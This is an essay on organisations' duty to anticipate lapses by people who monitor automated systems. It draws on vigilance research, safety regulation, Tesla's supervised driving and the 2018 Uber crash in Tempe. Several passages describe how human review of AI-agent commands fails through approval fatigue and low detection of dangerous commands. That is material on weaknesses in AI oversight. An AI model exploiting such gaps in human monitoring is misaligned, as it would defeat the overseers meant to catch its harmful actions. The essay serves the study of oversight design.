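# The organisational duty to anticipate and reduce attention failures in people who monitor automated systems

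## People who watch automated systems, and what organisations ask of them

Many organisations rely on a person, called a human monitor, to watch an automated system and step in when something goes wrong. For example, a technician watches the screens of a chemical plant. A driver watches the road while the car steers itself. A programmer reads, then allows or refuses, each command proposed by an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own).

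*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using it. "Deliberate" means that somebody assigns the role, trains the person who fills it and gives them a place in an organisation. The monitor must also understand when to intervene and have the power to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation that neglects this can leave its monitors responsible for harm they have no means of preventing, and everyone else with an illusion of control.

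People who monitor automated systems miss things even when they are well equipped. An attention failure occurs when a monitor misses something that it was their job to notice and that they could have noticed. The question is whether the organisation behind the system must plan for such failures or may rely on the person who took the job.

### Three arrangements

The oldest arrangement is employment. Control-room operators watch refineries and power stations for the companies that own them. Test-vehicle operators sit behind the wheel of experimental self-driving cars, like the one that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The employer decides nearly everything about the work, including how long shifts last, how many people share them, what the screens show and which alarms sound. It also keeps the profit and pays the operator a wage. Operators can come to work rested and sober,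 and they can complain, but they cannot redesign the control panel.

The equipment people are given can strongly affect how well they monitor a system. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the causes of several major accidents in its guide for managers, *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999). At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators failed to diagnose a valv​e that had stuck open. HSE attributes this to a poorly designed panel, the distraction of 100 alarms and inadequate training. In another case, a tunnel collapsed after the organisation had counted one person's experience as a safety measure, even though that person had no reliable instrument for detecting when the tunnel was becoming unstable. This doesn't seem to be an attention failure, because the expert had little to monitor.

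Customers become monitors when they buy a car with partial automation, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver must keep watching the road. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model S owner's manual, Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive and ready to take over at all times, and adds, "You are driving Model S at all times." Owners receive no training, and turn the system on by parking the car, reading a pop-up window and touching Yes.

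Tesla still designs the task. Its driver monitoring system uses a cabin camera to estimate whether the driver is paying attention, and the car issues escalating warnings if not. A driver who ignores them loses access to the automated system for the rest of the trip, and five such "strikeouts" suspend access for a week. Tesla can change these conditions by sending new software to cars it has already sold. Earlier versions required drivers to apply force to the steering wheel from time to time, the technology news site TechSpot reported, whereas Tesla now relies on the camera.

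Tesla also chooses what buyers hear about the product. After Germany called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, the company switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but kept the old name in the United States, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). In July 2026 it posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses the system to visit her family. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer quoted in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026), says of drivers who turn to the system because of slow reactions, poor vision or failing memory that "those same limits make them a poor backup for the software". White has a professional interest in the matter, but his point is valid regardless. Tesla earns money from the sale, and the driver gains convenience, independence or, for one Uber driver described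 by TechSpot, help with earning a living. The driver still decides whether to switch the system on, where to use it and whether to pick up a phone.

The user of an AI agent has an unusual monitoring job, because they are also trying to get something done. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it issues approval requests, which ask the user to allow or refuse an action. Anthropic tells users in its security documentation, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, whom companies urge to review and double-check without giving them the means to do it well.

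Three parties control this task. The vendor decides what triggers a request and how it reads. The user's employer, if there is one, sets deadlines and can set permissions for its staff. The user can tell the tool to stop asking about a given kind of command. All three stand to gain when the work goes faster, the vendor through subscriptions. The vendor can change the most at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests, and that in a test paid participants caught 13.6% of dangerous commands while an automated check caught 89%. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans. Users and administrators can switch back, but the vendor's decision ended the job of reading every command for many people.

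### Lapses, fatigue, impairment, lost skill and broken rules

After an accident, "human error" can stand for at least five different things, and the remedies for them differ.

A lapse of attention is brief and unintended. The term here covers both forgetting a step or an intention, which is what HSE means by "lapse", and the moment when a monitor's eyes or mind wander. HSE gives the example of an experienced tanker driver who had almost finished filling his vehicle with flammable liquid when a telephone rang. He ignored it for about five minutes, closed the valves, answered it, came back and drove off with the hose still attached. About a tonne of liquid escaped. The site had no device to stop a vehicle from driving away while connected. Such errors happen to experienced, well-trained and motivated people. HSE advises that training cannot eliminate them, but better design can make them less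 likely and less harmful.

Fatigue is a state that makes lapses more likely. HSE lists it among the conditions that raise the rate of error, along with thin staffing and overdemanding schedules, which often cause it. "Approval fatigue" is mostly a different problem. It is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more and more approval requests, and it can affect someone who is well rested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity on how this happens: people get used to the prompts and start approving without looking. It treats this as a weakness of the control itself.

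Impairment is a reduced capacity to do the job, whether from alcohol, drugs, illness or failing eyesight. Drinking before a shift is usually a choice, but loss of sight is involuntary, and a person who cannot see the hazard will miss it however hard they try.

A monitor who has lost skill may look at the right screen and no longer know what it means. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for the moment when they must take over. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without the machine. More rest would not restore lost skill. To an observer, missing information can look similar to lost skill. In another HSE case, an operator noticed the high-level alarms on a tank but ignored them because he wrongly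 thought it could not be full so soon. The inlet pipe had been enlarged, and he would have known this with better communication.

Finally, people break rules on purpose. HSE calls a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure a violation, and says most violations are well-meant attempts to get the job done, often where the task is badly designed or the rule is unworkable. Letting an AI agent act without review is a borderline case. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorted 290 reports about agents' handling of files, and in 80 of them users had let actions through without review. Some users turn on a mode that allows everything because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts in a session, and the paper treats this as accepting the risk. Turning on the mode is a decision rather than a lapse, and it is a violation only if someone, such as an employer, has forbidden it.

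Real incidents mix these categories, and records often don't show which ones were involved. An approval in a log looks the same whether the user trusted the agent, had stopped reading or was late with a delivery. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) raises this as a problem with treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust. The categories still matter because they call for different responses. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy safety regulator, NOPSEMA, recommends workplace design, fatigue management, independent checks, fewer interruptions and active supervision against slips and lapses. It rejects discipline for mistakes because nobody makes them on purpose.

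### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank remedies by how much they depend on people behaving well. The standard American version, the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), has five levels, with the most effective first. NIOSH wrote it for hazards that reach workers, such as toxic chemicals, so the right-hand column below adapts the levels to attention failures.

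| Level | General meaning | What it could mean for a monitored system |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Remove the hazard at its source | Do not run the system where a missed error could injure someone |
| Substitution | Use something safer instead | Let an AI agent work on a copy of the files |
| Engineering controls | Block the hazard, with little action needed from people | Brakes that act even if the driver does not |
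| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Training, rotation, rest breaks, written instructions |
| Personal protective equipment | Give the worker protective gear | No close equivalent |

Some versions of the hierarchy of controls give warnings their own level, between engineering and administrative controls. Telling someone to pay attention is an administrative control, and a weak one, because it doesn't change the shift, the screen or the system. *Managing human reliability*, from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, classes actions aimed at the individual as administrative controls, low on the hierarchy and ineffective against some types of error. In a companion model for hazards such as shift work, NIOSH puts interventions on the individual last, after engineering and administrative measures.

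HSE accepts that employers may expect people to take care at work, but says that relying on this is not enough to control risks. It describes a farm where everyone believed that reversing machinery was safe as long as people took care. The tractor had no mirrors, because it never went on the road, and the soles of one worker's boots had worn smooth. He fell in the mud and the spreader behind the tractor crushed him. Nobody there was looking for remedies such as mirrors and new boots, which would have cost little.

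A person who monitors an automated system is already one of the safeguards, and often protects other people. Watching demands constant human effort, so it ranks near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. An organisation that responds to a missed hazard by telling the monitor to concentrate is supporting one weak control with another. Some products combine controls from several levels. Tesla's attention warnings work only if the driver responds to them, but if the driver ignores them all and does not resume steering, the car slows to a stop on its own.

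The ranking is a rule of thumb for deciding where to look first. It does not show that rest breaks or training are useless, and NIOSH itself says that administrative controls can be effective.

### The argument for a duty, and the rival view

The case for an organisational duty has four premises.

1. Monitors' lapses of attention are predictable.
2. The organisation controls the conditions that produce them.
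3. Workable remedies exist.
4. Whoever controls a predictable hazard must take reasonable steps against it.

Conclusion: the organisation must take reasonable steps to anticipate and reduce attention failures among the people who monitor its systems.

HSE calls human failure "normal and predictable", which is close to premise 1. For the premise to hold, it is enough to know how often operators' attention lapses without knowing when a given operator's will, much as a fire insurer need not know which house will burn.

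Premise 2 seems solid for employers but less so for other organisations. HSE holds that organisational factors have the greatest influence on how people behave at work, though this is a regulator's general judgement and not a measurement. A carmaker cannot make a tired customer rest. With AI agents, the company that writes the approval request may never learn of the deadline that makes the user rush through it. So "the organisation" may be two or three organisations, each with part of the control.

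Without premise 3, the phrase "reasonable steps" would mean little. If that premise is false and nothing keeps monitors attentive for long, the hierarchy of controls would call for a system whose safety does not depend on anyone watching, and the organisation could not simply carry on as before.

Premise 4 is a claim about what people owe each other, and no experiment can settle it. The conclusion it supports is fairly modest and does not excuse the monitor. It requires organisations to take steps to anticipate and reduce attention failures, not to prevent every one, so an organisation could meet the duty and still have a monitor who misses something.

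The main rival view, which has strong arguments behind it, is that a competent adult who accepts the job of watching is responsible for watching. The monitor knows what the job is, and Tesla, for example, repeats it in many warnings. Only the monitor knows how they slept, and only they can put down their phone. They can also refuse the role or stop. Shifting blame to the organisation may give the person with the best view of the hazard less reason to look, and it is somewhat condescending to treat adults as a source of predictable faults. California likewise allows driver-assistance systems without relieving motorists of responsibility. Some people also seem able to stay attentive. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at Berkeley, has used Tesla's system for about half of his driving over 16 months, and told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that his eyes stay on the road the entire time, as TechSpot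 reported.

The same article quotes Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver whose car stopped for two pedestrians. "I didn't see them," he said. Neither anecdote shows how most drivers behave.

The rival view is most persuasive when a monitor turns up drunk or watches a film on duty, because those are choices. It is less persuasive about lapses, which nobody chooses. It also relies heavily on the words "competent" and "accepts", both of which are doubtful for a driver with failing eyesight who has touched Yes on a pop-up. The two positions conflict only if responsibility must belong to a single party, but a driver can be at fault for looking away even if the manufacturer is also at fault for making it likely that drivers would. The rival view must also assume that a willing and able person can keep watching a system that rarely fails, and experiments on attention since the 1940s have put that in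 doubt.

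## Why lapses of attention are predictable

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for small blips that indicated a German submarine. They were well trained and had an obvious reason to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer a watch went on, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, an American review of research on monitoring. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

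Mackworth published the results of a laboratory version in 1948. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle on a plain white surface, one step per second. Occasionally, 12 times in 20 minutes, it skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. Sessions lasted one hour, two hours, or two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

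Detection fell by about 10 per cent after the first half hour, according to the National Academies, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Participants who had a break recovered fully. Many later experiments with a wide range of tasks found a similar pattern. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

It is less clear whether telling people to concentrate helped. In one condition, participants also waited for a telephone call, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Shalev reports that waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but that it improved sharply when the call came. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, treat the call as a useful interruption and say that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. But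 the call both interrupted participants and encouraged them, so this result can't show which helped. Mackworth also told some participants to be on high alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone", but this made no difference. Feedback on performance did reduce the decline. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, also found that feedback helps, though how much depends on the person's cognitive ability.

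### Decrement, complacency and bias

People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. For example, an operator watching an automated controller fill a storage tank might catch nearly every brief pressure spike in the first half hour but fewer in the second, even though only the time on watch has changed.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. If the controller has worked perfectly for a year, the operator may look at the independent level gauge once a shift instead of once an hour. Complacency can affect even a well-rested person in the first minute of a shift.

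Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output over contrary evidence. For example, an operator may read a gauge that shows a tank is nearly full, yet believe the automated controller, which reports that it is 60% full. The operator noticed the evidence, so automation bias can cause an accident without any attention failure.

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine dealt with malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one. When monitoring was the only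 task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Constant reliability seems to have been a problem mainly when other work competed for attention, as it normally does when a driver talks to a passenger or a programmer uses an AI agent to meet a deadline.

Good automation may fail only once in several months, so experiments in which it fails many times in a session are unrealistic. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman therefore tested whether people would notice a single failure. Participants were more likely to miss it when it came late in the session and when they had other tasks.

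Experience gives limited protection. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. These findings count against relying mainly on written instructions, but they don't show that all training is useless against every kind of miss. In a 1981 experiment that the National Academies describe, Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch. Such training suits a signal that always looks the same, such as a particular warning light, but it seems less likely to prepare someone for a fault that nobody has seen before.

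### Rare faults and better machines

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of cancer screening. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

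People can miss rare items far more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players have little to lose, so these figures are a poor guide to how many weapons a trained officer would miss. The gap between the two rates is more informative because the same players produced both.

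Some of these misses may be keypress errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who almost always answer "no target" sometimes develop a habit of pressing that key too fast. But attention matters too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

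The effect has also proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried, including pairing up searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare targets. It also produced more false alarms, which cause problems in radiology and baggage screening.

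Good automation makes failures rare, which leaves operators short of practice. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* explains why rare failures also make monitoring harder. Designers automate a process partly because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including watching for failures. Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Adding an alarm does not remove the need for monitoring, because somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

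Bainbridge also noted that when a computer is installed because it decides faster than people do, or weighs more factors, its operators can't check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. As automation improves, monitors therefore have fewer faults to find and are less able to tell when one has occurred.

Better automation can make the whole system safer even when the monitor misses a larger share of failures. Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its monitor misses 10% of the failures, so ten go unnoticed. Engineers then improve the machine until it fails ten times a year, but the monitor, who now sees so few failures, misses 40% of them. The number that go unnoticed falls from ten to four, but a manager who assumed the monitor would still miss 10% would have expected only one.

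### Why detection falls

Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the vigilance decrement. Part of the difficulty is that a falling detection rate can have several causes, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to vigilance since the early 1960s, separates two of them. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person can tell a signal from background noise. The criterion, written c here, measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting a signal. Both come from the hit rate H (the share of signals reported) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of non-signals reported):

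d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to report. The invented figures below show two ways detection could fall from 90% to 78%.

| Situation | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
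| Later, if the monitor wants more evidence | 78% | 1.6% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Later, if the monitor's mind is elsewhere 13% of the time | 78% | 4.4% | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the monitor sees as well as ever when attending and has not become more cautious, but the missing responses still make the formulas show lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate warn about confusing lapses of attention with real changes in these two measures.

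Researchers have disagreed for decades about why people miss more signals the longer they monitor. By the late 1970s, most experiments pointed to a stricter criterion, meaning that people needed more evidence before reporting a signal. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, fell only in some demanding tasks. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues objected that participants in modern experiments raise so few false alarms that the rate has almost no room to fall, so a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity. Researchers can now estimate lapses of attention separately by checking whether people miss even strong signals. McCarley and Yamani did this in 2021 and found a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Another group applied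 the method to a larger set of data and found evidence for lapses rather than lost sensitivity.

A monitor who sees a flicker and decides that it is nothing has not had a lapse of attention. If the vigilance decrement were entirely a change in the monitor's criterion for reporting a signal, it would be weak evidence that lapses are predictable. The newer work suggests that the criterion changes and lapses also become more common.

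There are several explanations for these changes, and they point to different remedies. The oldest one still widely used is that watching is hard work and depletes limited mental resources. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that harder tasks produce a steeper decline, especially after lost sleep. If this explanation is right, short watches, rest and easy-to-read displays should help. For example, it would make sense to limit how long airport staff watch X-ray images without a break.

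Others attribute these lapses to boredom. With so little to do, people stop engaging with the task and think about something else. Hemmerich and colleagues report that some people perform worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and that participants say their minds wander more as a session goes on. The remedy would be to make the work more varied or interesting, which conflicts with the advice to lighten the load. An organisation that picks the wrong explanation could make its monitors perform worse. One experiment found that performance declined under light and heavy workloads but not under a moderate one, though later studies have not always replicated this. In the 1993 flight simulation, the extra work that kept participants busy took their attention away from the automation.

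Then there are explanations in which the monitor is behaving fairly sensibly. Someone new to a watch tends to expect too many signals. As the minutes pass and little happens, they lower that expectation and ask for stronger evidence before reporting anything. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this account. Signal detection theory even gives the ideal threshold, if correct answers carry no extra reward:

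threshold = (probability of no fault ÷ probability of a fault) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

An operator's threshold for reporting a fault is how many times more likely the evidence must be if there is a fault than if there is none. When one event in a hundred is a fault and misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the best threshold is 99. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, it falls to 1. When a high threshold causes misses, the remedy is to change what operators expect or the consequences of their errors, for example by giving them feedback, or by not reprimanding them for stopping the production line when there is no fault. Approval fatigue may partly result from a high threshold, since a user who has seen hundreds of harmless requests has reason to expect another.

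A related theory holds that people constantly weigh the task against other things they could be thinking about, which would make interest and incentives important. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe two recent studies in which raising participants' motivation and interest reduced both the drift of attention and the decline in performance. However, Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that rewards help only briefly.

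Both reviews express doubt that any single theory will fully explain why detection falls, as do Lupiáñez and colleagues. An organisation can still expect misses, because all of these theories were built to explain that decline. But it needs to test its remedy on its own operators, since a change that helps a tired operator may not help a bored one.

### Dull tasks, different people and steady performers

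Critics can fairly object that almost no real job consists of watching a pointer go round a blank dial. The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and calls the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. He argues that it arises because experimenters impose the task on people who would never choose it.

Employers impose watches too, so if Hancock is right that imposed watching makes attention fail, they have all the more reason to expect failures. An operator on a night shift did not choose what to look at or for how long. There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which drivers of automated cars became worse at detecting critical events over time, and others that found similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. Mackworth's research began with a failure in the field, where a missed signal could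 mean a sunken ship.

Some people doing realistic work show little or no decline, which is a harder problem for the premise. In one study, mammogram readers' ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall with time. Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that the high stakes kept them motivated. Another possible reason is that mammogram readers often set their own pace, which can help in vigilance tasks. The National Academies describe experiments by Adams and colleagues in which participants watched 6 to 36 signal sources for several hours with little or no decline. Klein and Feltmate report the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detection does not decline when a signal stays visible until someone responds.

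These results show that not every monitor gets worse after half an hour. But performance can be steady and still poor. Adams's participants missed many signals throughout, and radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare, whether or not they get worse during a session. An organisation should care about the total number of misses, and the decrement is only one contributor. Broadbent's point also supports a duty, because the organisation decides whether a warning stays on the screen.

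A group's average detection rate drops steeply and then levels off, but Hemmerich and colleagues note that this curve rarely fits an individual well. Some people's attention stays steady, while other people's lapses and returns. A transport researcher who says his eyes never leave the road may be telling the truth, and a group average is not evidence that he will stop looking after 30 minutes.

### Predicting a rate and predicting a moment

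The claim that lapses of attention are predictable requires only a forecast for the group of operators. Suppose a company has 20 operators who each face five genuine faults a year and miss one fault in ten on average. The company should expect about ten misses a year, even though the operator on duty will probably catch any given fault. If the misses are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000.

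Misses are unlikely to be independent. They may cluster on the night shift or around one badly placed display. Clustering makes the yearly total harder to forecast, but it also helps the company see where to look for causes.

The moment of a lapse is also partly predictable. Lupiáñez and colleagues report that Shelat and colleagues used patterns in people's response times to identify lapses that were about to happen, and that Zheng and colleagues used brain recordings to tell attention from mind-wandering. Such methods may eventually give a few seconds' warning that a lapse has become more likely. However, response times are only available when people respond often, and someone who watches a reliable machine may go hours without touching anything. The company also couldn't use these methods to plan next month's rota.

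Laboratory results are a poor basis for forecasting how often an organisation's monitors will miss faults. In the baggage game, the same players missed 8% of the more common items and 73% of the rarest. An organisation can use the experiments to identify conditions that make misses more likely, such as long watches, rare faults, steady automation and competing work, but it has to measure how many faults its own monitors miss.

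## When an organisation should have foreseen a lapse

Courts and safety engineers usually ask whether a lapse was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable organisation in the same position would have expected it. What the managers actually expected matters less. A company that never measured how often the people monitoring its systems miss faults therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody there expected a lapse, although it is not at fault for missing what nobody could have known.

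### Known, knowable and merely imaginable

Sometimes an organisation already knows from incident reports, disciplinary files or tests that its monitors miss things. Anthropic, for example, knows from its own test that people reviewing an agent's commands can miss most of the dangerous ones.

A firm opening its first control room has no record of missed alarms, but a reasonable firm would read the decades of research on why operators miss them, or hire someone who has. Knowledge that is common in the field therefore counts towards what the firm should have foreseen, even if its managers didn't have that knowledge.

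Other failures are merely imaginable, such as an operator fainting at the moment when the main alarm and its backup both fail. Almost anything looks foreseeable once it has happened, so courts try to exclude possibilities this remote. An American court held in 1957 that reasonable foreseeability does not extend to "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". Kenneth Ross, a lawyer who advises manufacturers, quotes the phrase in In Compliance Magazine's *Failure to Follow Warnings and Instructions* but finds it of limited help to them, because a jury decides only after the event what was foreseeable.

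In 1963 the English Court of Appeal held that an employer was not liable for a factory explosion because nobody had known that it could happen. Someone had accidentally knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten liquid, which then exploded. The judgment, published by the online law library BAILII, repeats an earlier ruling that "even a fool is wise" after the event, so responsibility depends on the foresight of a reasonable man.

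Human carelessness is much easier to foresee than an unknown chemical reaction. In *Hindle v Birtwhistle* (1897), half a century before Mackworth's clock experiment, Mr Justice Wills said that anyone judging whether machinery is dangerous must consider the chance that the worker in charge will be careless, and how often that is likely to happen. He called it a question of degree, so an organisation needs some idea of how often people slip.

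### Foreseeable misuse

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), a general standard for machine designers, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The American machine-tool standard ANSI B11 uses almost the same wording. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in an online technical dictionary, extends the definition to any product, process or service, so it can also apply to software.

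The term has since spread to automated systems. ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of assisted and automated driving, covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. The EU's AI Act defines it as using an AI system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

"Misuse" is an odd word for a wandering mind, but a machine designed for a watchful operator is not running as intended when the operator stops watching, and inattention is among the most predictable human behaviours. The draft revision of the ISO standard partly avoids the awkward wording with a clause on "unintended behaviour of the operator or reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a designer need not decide which of the two a lapse in attention is.

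Once designers accept that inattention is foreseeable, they have to treat it like any other hazard, estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be and then trying to reduce the risk. European machinery law likewise requires manufacturers to include foreseeable misuse when they assess a machine's risks. In 2000 the European Commission proposed going further. Its draft law, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2000)899* (2000), required designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This requirement was in a list of ergonomic principles, next to leaving enough room for the operator's body. On this view, a task that demands hours of concentration is badly designed.

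Courts are less consistent, especially when someone has ignored a warning. Ross says it is of course foreseeable that users will ignore warnings. Yet in 2023 an Indiana court ruled for a company after a man died cutting an empty drum with a flame, against the instructions on a prominent label, holding that the company could not reasonably have expected this. A Massachusetts court was stricter in 1978, holding that a designer cannot avoid liability by simply warning of a danger if a slight change in design would prevent a serious injury.

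The Indiana ruling makes more sense as a judgement about who should bear the consequences than as a prediction, because a company that sells thousands of drums can expect that someone will ignore the label. An organisation can foresee that people will break a rule and still argue that those people are responsible for the harm, but it should make that argument openly instead of saying it was surprised.

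### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash and what the company knew beforehand in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

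The car was a modified Volvo SUV on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. A 44-year-old operator sat alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the automated system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The 49-year-old pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The table combines data from the car with video of the operator.

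| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 seconds | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
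| 2.6 seconds | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Returns to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around, and holds back braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
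| 0.02 seconds | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

Uber's system tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without identifying that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

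Then the system held off braking for one second, a pause that Uber called action suppression. The pause applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations in which avoiding a collision required braking harder, or more abruptly, than certain limits. Uber was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. At the speed recorded in Tempe, the car covered about 60 feet during that second.

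After the pause, the system braked as hard as Uber allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. The operator in Tempe therefore got her first alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when even a fully attentive person could have done almost nothing. In practice, Uber was relying on her to notice the pedestrian unaided.

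She was in a poor position to do so. The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she had spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. The phone was out of the camera's view, but records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators communicated with the system, but data from the tablet contradict this.

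The NTSB also estimated how long an attentive driver would have had to react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the crash site, just after the pedestrian had entered the nearer of the two lanes she had to cross. Even a careful driver might not have seen her before that, because people don't usually scan beyond their lane in a bend. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at maximum braking, which would have left an attentive driver between 2 and 4 seconds to notice her and start braking, depending on when they first saw her. The road was lit and nothing blocked the view. The operator looked up about one second before impact.

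### What Uber knew beforehand

Uber banned phone use in its test cars and knew that operators broke the ban. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 who had done so by examining video from cameras that faced the operators. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

Supervisors rarely looked at this video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. Uber also recorded only the checks that found a breach. It knew of 18 cases but not how many operators it had checked, so it could not tell whether phone use was rare or routine. It employed 254 operators in Tempe alone. The true number of cases was at least 18 and could have been far higher.

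Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved in the crash. If she behaved on earlier trips as she did on the last one, a few minutes of video would probably have revealed it. Uber rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures how well someone watches the road.

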